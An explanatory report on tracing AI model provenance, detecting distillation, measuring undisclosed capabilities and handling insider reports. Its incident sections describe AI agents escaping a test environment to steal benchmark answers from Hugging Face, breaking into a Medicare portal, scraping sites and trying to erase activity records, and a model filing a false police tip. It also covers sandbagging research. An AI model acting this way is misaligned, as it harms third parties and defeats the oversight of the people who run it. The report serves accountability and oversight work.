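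*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small open model, Pythia-1.4b, agreed with one of its fine-tuned versions on 77.1% of prompts and with ten unrelated models on 48.8% to 64.5%. For the closest of these ten controls, the average of the two agreement rates is 0.708. If the test used 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(2 × 0.708 × 0.292 ÷ 1,000), or 0.0203, and the z-score is (0.771 − 0.645) ÷ 0.0203, or 6.2. Chance would produce a z-score at least this high about three times in ten billion. The other controls give still smaller p-values, so the test correctly reports a relationship.

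The same figures also include a false alarm. Pythia-1.4b agreed on 79.8% of prompts with a model that its developers had trained separately on nearly the same data, more than with its own fine-tuned version. Kuditipudi and colleagues calculated a p-value of about one in 100,000 for that pair. The z-test correctly detected that the models were unusually similar, but the similarity came from the data. Sending more prompts would only strengthen the false evidence that one model was built from the other.

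Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it detected 80% to 90% of derived models (recall), and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct (precision). Precision fell as they added prompts, because the test began to pick up similarities unrelated to derivation. Choosing more informative prompts gave the same accuracy with only 500.

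These figures may not carry over to an investigation. Most of the benchmark models were derived from others, and precision falls when derived models are rarer. If only 20 of 1,000 models were derived, a test with a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of 26%. The benchmark models also had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

Precision also depends on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, it fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other, which included many specialised models. If the suspect model specialises in writing code, the controls should too.

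Mismatched prompt formats cause further errors. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (*Stemma*, 2026) found that Nikolić and colleagues' test did no better than chance when the parent received plain text and the suspect received prompts in a chat format. Their own method uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in the same way, because an unrelated model should rarely make the same mistakes. Across 770 pairs, it detected 87.8% of related models at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 19.4% for the older test. The gap was much smaller when both models received plain text.

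Stemma needs the parent's log probabilities to choose the questions, and a developer who knew the question bank could train the suspect model to answer differently. Stemma also counts distilled models as positive cases, so a match doesn't show whether the developer had the parent's weights.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether a suspect model shows traces of the order in which the parent saw its training examples. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so this order is specific to one training run. Models remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. If the suspect predicts the parent's later examples better than its earlier ones, it must be connected to that run. A model trained on the same texts in another order would show no such pattern, so shared data alone can't explain a match.

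The tester takes a random sample of the parent model's training texts and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. Subtracting the same measurement for an unrelated reference model removes the effect of some texts being easier to predict than others. The tester then correlates the results with the order in which the parent was trained on the texts.

The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. The z-score is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a z-score of about 3 with 100,000 texts and 10 with a million.

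The test gave a p-value of at most one in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. The clearest failures were small models that further training had badly damaged. The test also exposed an error in public documentation, as a widely used Pythia model had apparently been trained on a different version of the dataset than the one its developers listed.

Kuditipudi and colleagues report that testing through a commercial API costs about $179. The main obstacle is that the tester needs to know the order of the parent model's training data, which most companies keep secret. A company could run the test itself or disclose the order of only part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

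In small experiments, the test also worked on text alone, without access to the suspect model. It needed only 320 tokens to link a text to a model, but the tester had to retrain parts of the parent model several times. This method lost its power once the suspect had trained on new material equal to about 1% of the original training run.

### Inferring distillation from outputs

Distillation is harder to prove because two models can resemble each other for many reasons, a problem Finlayson (2026) summarises as "Similarity is not provenance" in the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*. For example, AI-written text is now common on the web, so a developer that never queried a rival's model may still have trained on that model's answers.

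Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test whether a model was distilled from a teacher model by comparing it with "shadow models" they train themselves. Some shadow models learn from the teacher's written reasoning, and others learn only from reference answers. The tester measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning and compares its score with theirs. The test caught every distilled model at a 2% false-alarm rate. However, it covered only one teacher and one type of student, and the models that weren't distilled had not trained on web text containing the teacher's answers. Such training is the most likely source of false alarms.

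A developer can make distillation easier to prove by watermarking its outputs in advance. One common watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. A model trained on this text picks up a weaker form of the preference. If half the tokens should be green by chance and 52% of a suspect model's tokens are green, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a z-score of only 1.3. A sample of 10,000 gives a z-score of 4, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

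*Watermark Basins* (2026) cites work from 2020 that detected watermarks in models when only 1% of the training data carried them, and later work that extended the idea to language models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) watermarked a model's visible reasoning by rewriting it, and detected the watermark in student models with essentially no false alarms. Watermarks distinguish a particular teacher model's outputs from similar text, but they don't show whether the student's developer bought the outputs, copied them from the web or took them from a customer.

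Planted fingerprints protect the weights instead. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. If another company's model gives the same response to that prompt, that is strong evidence that its weights were copied. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most fingerprinted models kept their fingerprints after quantisation and further training on two public datasets. Outsiders can't use either technique without the developer's secret. A developer that reveals the secret to prove its case may not be able to use it again.

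### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It described more than 16 million exchanges with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which reached Claude through commercial proxy services that spread the traffic. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using disguised routes to collect outputs from OpenAI's models.

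Anthropic said it had linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and other technical indicators. Only Anthropic, its infrastructure partners and possibly the proxy services can see this evidence. Outsiders know the totals and the types of task involved, such as reasoning and coding, but can't check whether the accounts belonged to the companies or whether the answers were used for training. The DeepSeek figure of 150,000 exchanges is particularly hard to interpret, since a company could plausibly generate that many by testing a rival's model.

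TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it published its report.

An independent researcher could check part of the accusation if Anthropic shared its logs. All three companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the researcher could measure whether those models predict the answers sent to the suspect accounts better than they predict comparable answers sent to other customers. Training on web data alone should not produce a difference, because neither set of answers would normally be public.

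### Licences, contracts and trade secrets

The legal consequences depend on what the developer took and under what terms. Qwen2.5-14B has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and sell the result if they keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. If Huawei had built Pangu from it, doing so would have been lawful in itself, and the main problems would have been missing notices and a false claim of independent development.

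Meta's terms are stricter. As Kuditipudi and colleagues note, the Llama 3 licence requires products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3". From version 3.1, a developer that distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must also start the model's name with "Llama", so the licence covers distillation. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, so a claim over them may have to rest on contract.

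Distillation claims also usually rest on contract. The leading American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic alleged breaches of its terms and regional restrictions. But a contract binds only those who accepted it, and a company that finds the same outputs on a public website usually hasn't accepted the developer's terms. Copyright offers little help because US law protects only works with a human author.

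Trade-secret law can reach people who never signed a contract, but it protects only secret information, which rules out published weights but not necessarily closed models. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, but not reverse engineering. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks more like misrepresentation, while studying the answers from an honest account looks more like reverse engineering. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large part of a public database could be improper, even though anyone could look up individual entries. A developer could make the same argument about millions of automated queries.

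Congress is considering a more specific law, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was introduced in the House in April 2026. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on preventing distillation, cites the bill.

These claims belong to the owner of the original model, so a customer or journalist who detects copying can't bring them. If the developer sold the model as its own work, a consumer-protection agency may still be able to act, using a provenance test as evidence that the advertising was false.

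## Estimating capabilities that a developer has not disclosed

Knowing which model a service runs, or which model it was built from, doesn't show what it can do. Developers publish test scores when they launch a model but seldom after later updates, and may publish nothing about models that only their staff use. Outsiders can test a model they can query, but for an internal model they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a published proof or a break-in at another company.

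### Telling a capability change from a change of style

Tests that detect any change in a model's outputs don't show whether the model became better or worse. A new version may write longer answers, or flatter the user more, and still solve exactly the same problems. Measuring ability takes questions with definite answers:

1. Write several hundred questions on the abilities of interest and keep them private. Published questions can end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it more capable.
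2. Fix the model version, temperature, amount of reasoning, length limit, system prompt and tools, and record them all.
3. Run the whole set and save every answer in full.
4. Rerun the same set later with the same settings, and compare the results question by question.
5. Read the answers whose marks changed.

Reading the answers catches marking errors. An automatic marker set to accept "0.5" may reject "1/2", so a change in formatting can look like a loss of ability. Refusals need a separate count, because a new safety filter can lower the score without any loss of ability. A provider can also change a default without changing the weights, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning in March 2026. This changes the capability that customers get by default, but a test that fixes the amount of reasoning would miss it, so it is worth running the set at the default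 settings too.

Test questions must be hard enough to leave room for improvement. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Neither test could measure much further progress.

### How many questions are enough

If the investigator uses different questions on each date, the number needed on each date is approximately:

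n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after the change. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate (significance level) at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the detection rate (power) at 80%. For a fall from 70% to 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 questions on each date.

Asking the same questions both times usually takes far fewer, because the comparison then depends only on the questions whose result changed. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, uses this statistic:

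z = (right before and wrong now − wrong before and right now) ÷ √(total number that changed)

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly in March and 325 of the same questions correctly in June. If 50 answers went from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, z is 25 ÷ √75, or 2.89. A difference at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand if the model had not changed. An analyst who compared only the two totals would get a z of 1.69 and a p-value of 0.09, and would miss the decline.

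The numbers in the table grow quickly as the change gets smaller. The last column assumes that, in every case, 5% of the questions go from wrong to right.

| Fall in correct answers | Different questions, number on each date | Same questions on both dates |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 | 155 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 470 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,300 | 8,600 |

Pairing helps only because a model tends to get the same questions right each time, so randomness in its answers weakens this advantage. A question that a model answers correctly half the time will change its result in half of all reruns, even if the model has not changed. Asking each question several times on each date and comparing the averages reduces this noise.

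The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same passage aren't, because a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong. If results within such groups have a correlation of 0.3, the same precision requires 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times as many questions. A set of 1,370 questions would then give only as much precision as about 620 independent ones.

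### How the test setup changes the score

Most tests run a model inside other software, called a harness, which passes it the questions, stores its notes and runs its tools. Changing the harness can affect a score more than switching to a new version of the model does.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives AI agents interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal, so success depends on exploration and memory. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to the provider's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026), but 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

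Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
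| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Changing the harness raised the older model's score by 37.2 points and the newer model's by 29.7. Comparing the older model's 62.7% with the standard harness to the newer model's 100% with the changed one would therefore attribute to the update an improvement that came mostly from the harness.

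Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction, because the harness still needed a model that could solve the puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra can do better than 70.3% with good support, but a customer making a plain API request would get less than 100%. An investigator looking for a change should use the same harness throughout. To estimate the most a model can do, the investigator should try several harnesses and report the best score along with the setup that produced it.

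### Why a failed test doesn't show that an ability is absent

A correct answer to a hard unpublished question is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a wrong answer doesn't rule the ability out, because a different prompt, harness or budget might elicit it.

A model that repeatedly fails a task may still be able to do it. If it fails all 100 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3 ÷ 100, or 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. One success may be enough in hacking, where an attacker can check each attempt automatically. The 3% limit also applies only to the tester's setup.

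Safeguards also hide abilities from outsiders, who can test a product only with its safeguards on. When OpenAI measured the hacking skills of its models in July 2026, it switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, according to its technical report on the incident that followed.

An outsider can't tell from a pass count whether a model has lost skill or become more likely to refuse. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. An outsider would need the full transcripts to see why.

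A model may also perform worse on purpose when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems and let it read a document about the consequences of its score. It answered 99% correctly when the document gave it a reason to do well, but only 34% when the document warned that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on general questions. A low score on a dangerous subject may therefore understate a model's ability even when its general score is normal.

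Investigators can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They ask it the same questions in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like a customer's ordinary request, and compare the results using McNemar's test. A clear difference is evidence that the form affects the model's answers. If there is no difference, the model may still have recognised both forms as tests.

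Where a provider sells fine-tuning, it is a stronger way to uncover hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover it. This may work less well on models that hide abilities for reasons other than being trained to do so.

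### Traces of models used only inside a company

Nobody outside a company can run these tests on a model that only its staff use, but outsiders can still collect evidence that the model exists and, in some cases, of what it has done.

| Trace | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific result credited to an unreleased model | The company had a model that could contribute to such work by that date | How much people helped, how many attempts failed, how good the model is at other work |
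| Unfamiliar model name in published code or an app | The company has at least considered a product or version with that name | Whether it is a new model, and what it can do |
| Job advertisement | What the company plans to build, run or guard | Whether it exists yet |
| Statement by staff | That an unreleased model exists, and roughly how strong it is | Measured performance |
| Incident in somebody else's systems | What a model did, and when | Which company and model were responsible |

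Of these traces, scientific results are the best evidence of ability because other experts can check the work. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Each result shows that the model reached at least that level once, with whatever help and computing power it had.

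Results can also show that a company used a model before releasing it. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra says the model has "already helped solve" long-standing open problems in mathematics, so people were working with it before the launch. The announcement does not date that work, and a result's publication date shows only that the model existed by then.

Code and job advertisements are much weaker evidence. A model name in a configuration file may belong to a minor variant or an abandoned project. An advertisement for engineers to serve models to a company's own staff suggests internal deployment, but every large developer uses its own models internally, so the advertisement is little evidence of an unreported deployment. Code and advertisements are mainly useful for timing. If a new name appears in an app a week before staff begin to describe a new model, both may refer to the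 same system.

### What staff told Axios

The broadest staff account is Mills's Axios article of 24 November 2026, which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some wanted to deploy future models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

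In their statements to Axios, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied that such models exist. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

The account is therefore good evidence that stronger internal models existed in November 2026, but poor evidence of how much stronger they were. Even if the anonymous sources are completely honest, "far more powerful" is an impression, not a measurement. Employees who fear a release may also stress the danger, and two dozen people in the same debates may be repeating the same few internal results.

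Mills also cites the Riemann proof and a hacking incident as public signs of what unreleased models can do. An investigator who has already recorded those events should not count them again as independent support for the staff accounts.

### Incidents that outsiders notice

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to the ExploitGym test. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

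OpenAI did not know it was responsible until it contacted Hugging Face about another matter. Its investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's technical report later attributed most of the activity to "a highly capable, internal-only research model", with GPT-5.6 Sol also taking part. Hugging Face could see from its own records what the attacker could do, but only OpenAI could connect the attack to an unreleased model.

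Researchers can also search the records of services that agents use. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined a public log of web addresses that people submit for security scans. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents, with weaker evidence of agent activity from November 2025 and good evidence from 6 March 2026. Earlier reports of such activity went back only to May.

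The agents had tried to hack three providers of public data while doing ordinary research tasks. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of the attempts succeeded, but the log is incomplete. They linked two of the attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. This link is an inference, and another developer's agents might look similar if they had the same research tasks. OpenAI's earlier confirmation makes it less likely that another developer's agents made these two attempts than the others in the log.

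Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, studied the period from March to 20 September and found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, most of it public, from 55 websites (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). Its researchers also found evidence that the agents had tried to erase records of their activity, so searches of this kind probably undercount such activity.

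### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip site

Unlike Hugging Face, most victims don't notice the incident themselves. In two other cases from 2026, a break-in or a false report went unnoticed in a public body's systems for nearly three months, until the developer told the public body about it.

| | Australian Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip site |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 18 July |
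| Who found it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Discovery | By 12 August | More than two months after the event |
| Developer told the public body | 10 September | 7 October |
| Public disclosure | 24 September | 9 October |
| Time from event to notice | 83 days | 81 days |

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, and describes the agent as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

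OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public announcement on 24 September. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

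Outside researchers nearly found the case on their own. On the day of the announcement, Cable and colleagues published findings that included attempts to hack the same health institute on 20 and 21 June, about two days after the Medicare break-in. The agents therefore probably tried the institute more than once, but the log did not include the successful break-in.

The Philadelphia case involved a public model. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a site for public tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Police did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the entry in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

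The exact date Anthropic found the tip isn't public. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that it was more than two months after the event, which puts the discovery between 18 September and 7 October. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which does not name the organisations affected. The police statement identified the site.

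The Philadelphia case revealed an unreported use of Haiku 4.5 but nothing about hidden abilities, since anyone could already buy access to that model. The Medicare case is better evidence of ability, because an agent given an ordinary research task found and used a flaw in a government server. Whichever model the agent ran on had at least that much hacking skill in June.

### What developers miss in their own searches

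A developer may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the company came across while preparing material for METR, an outside research group. In August it found a fourth case in those transcripts, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

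Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If four is the true total, the first search had a detection rate of 75%. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, and any case that both searches missed would lower the rate.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A company's silence about its internal models is therefore weak evidence that the models have done nothing worth reporting.

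### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

Past releases give a rough idea of how long a developer may have a model before the public does. Developers seldom say when staff first used a model, so the starting dates below mark different events.

| Model | Earliest dated sign | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
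| OpenAI o3 | Announcement of test scores, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Incident with an early version, January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At most 5 weeks |

The gaps for o3 and Opus 4.6 are minimums, since staff must have had both models before the first dated sign of each. Public release dates can also mislead. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 but did not confirm this until 14 March, so some people used the model for weeks without knowing it.

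If the next gap resembled these three, it would have a one in four chance of being longer than all of them. The research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof was in use by November 2026. A gap of five weeks to seven months would mean that a public model of that strength appears between late December 2026 and June 2027.

That range is probably too narrow. The table includes only models that reached the public, because the gap can't be measured for models that a developer kept for itself or abandoned. The staff who spoke to Axios described a debate about never releasing some models, and the gap for those would never close. Competition pushes developers to release sooner, because a company that holds back its best model gives its rivals time to catch up.

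A gap in months also doesn't directly measure a gap in ability. A four-month lead means a larger gap in ability when models are improving quickly. Companies often add safeguards or train a model further before release, so the public version may be weaker than the internal one at some tasks and better at others. After release, an outsider can run a private question set on the public version to check whether it can do what the company said the internal model could do. A failure would not show that the internal model lacked those abilities, because the company may have used a better harness, more computing power or fewer safeguards.

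## Receiving and checking reports from insiders

Tests and incidents can reveal that an unreleased model exists, but they rarely show who uses it every day or which safety reviews the company skipped. That information is in access lists, review forms and internal messages, so usually only the developer's staff and close partners can provide it. These insiders may be mistaken or have seen only part of what happened, and some risk their jobs by talking.

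### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had also heard that Microsoft did not get prior approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. The Times published his account on 4 June 2024, 17 to 29 months after the test began.

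Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* places the confirmation after a New Yorker investigation in 2026, but that date is uncertain. OpenAI replied more generally in June 2024, saying it was proud of its safety record and pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

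Kokotajlo's claim was second-hand, and the company concerned had denied it. It came out alongside an open letter from current and former AI company employees, which Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised for offering few details. An editor in 2024 could reasonably have called the claim unproven, but its central part was true.

Later accounts add that OpenAI's board did not hear of the test through official channels. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had advised against the test, and board member Tasha McCauley learned of it informally after a meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Altman did not tell the board. The two accounts may share some former board members as sources, so their agreement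 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Microsoft has said that the joint board reviewed GPT-4. That is compatible with Kokotajlo's account, because the board could have done so after the test in India and before the public launch in 2023.

Outside testing would not have settled the matter. Some members of the public who used Microsoft's experimental chatbot complained about its behaviour, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. But they had no GPT-4 answers to compare with the chatbot's, and chatbot answers could not have shown whether a safety board had met.

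### Where an insider can report

| Channel | Who may use it | What happens to a report | Figures on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal process under SB 53 | Covered employees of large developers; other staff probably can for violations of law | Monthly updates to the employee, quarterly reports to officers and directors | No duty to publish any |
| California Attorney General's hotline | Employees reporting violations of law; covered employees can also report catastrophic risks | Referral to the appropriate authority | First yearly report due 1 January 2027 |
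| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider | Review by the AI Office, with follow-up questions through a secure inbox | None on the tool's official page |
| Support organisation or lawyer | Anyone | Advice on the law and the choice of channel | No official count |
| Journalist | Anyone | Checking, then possible publication | No official count |

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not send that person its quarterly updates on these reports. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that companies can probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people may use the process, and that the law doesn't forbid them to try.

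The Attorney General's hotline covers all industries. LawAI says that California's external channels have no confidentiality requirement, but according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, must keep the caller's and employer's identities confidential during the initial review. The analysis mentions no such duty after that review.

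The yearly report will contain only anonymised totals of the covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It may therefore show how many people came forward but not which companies they worked for.

The EU's AI Act whistleblower tool opened in November 2025 and accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The first steps have deadlines of 7 and 14 working days, and the AI Office gives feedback within three to six months. Outsiders who suspect a breach can use a separate form, but must give their name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

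Insiders can also report to legislators. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Coxon's main warning was that AI could become too powerful to control, which an investigator can't check the way they can check a report of a particular deployment.

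It is usually best for an insider to see a lawyer before reporting, because the choice of channel affects their legal protection and their conversations with the lawyer are privileged. Conversations with an adviser who isn't a lawyer, or working for one, generally aren't privileged. AIWI, which supports AI insiders, directs people to lawyers who work for free.

Journalists can act without waiting for a legal violation. The press made the India test public, and Senator Warren and Representative Trahan then cited the Times article in a letter to OpenAI (*Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*). The staff who described stronger unreleased models in November 2026 also went to a news outlet. But SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

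### Protection in California

*Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.law). The next section prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate (FindLaw).

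The employee does not have to be right, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from certain causes, such as help with making a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

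California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, including SB 53. Suppose an engineer at a large developer finds that colleagues are using an undisclosed model that never had a safety review. If the company's published framework requires a review before internal use, skipping it breaks SB 53, and the engineer can safely report it to the state. If the framework has no such requirement, there may be no violation, and the engineer would then need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic to be protected.

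SB 53 might not cover a repeat of the India case either, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the law's threshold.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. But an employee who used the internal process in good faith but without reasonable cause has no claim under this section of the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

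### Protection in the EU

The EU tool opened more than eight months before the matching legal protection began. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission as saying that protection against retaliation for AI Act reports would start on 2 August 2026. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive began to cover the Act on that date. AIWI advised that before then, insiders might be protected only if the breach also fell under another EU law that the Directive already covered.

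The Directive protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be slow to apply it to the AI Act. To be protected, people must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and concerned a breach. The Directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

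An engineer in San Francisco can report to EU regulators but may not be protected for doing so, because SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include foreign regulators.

### The federal bill and trade secrets

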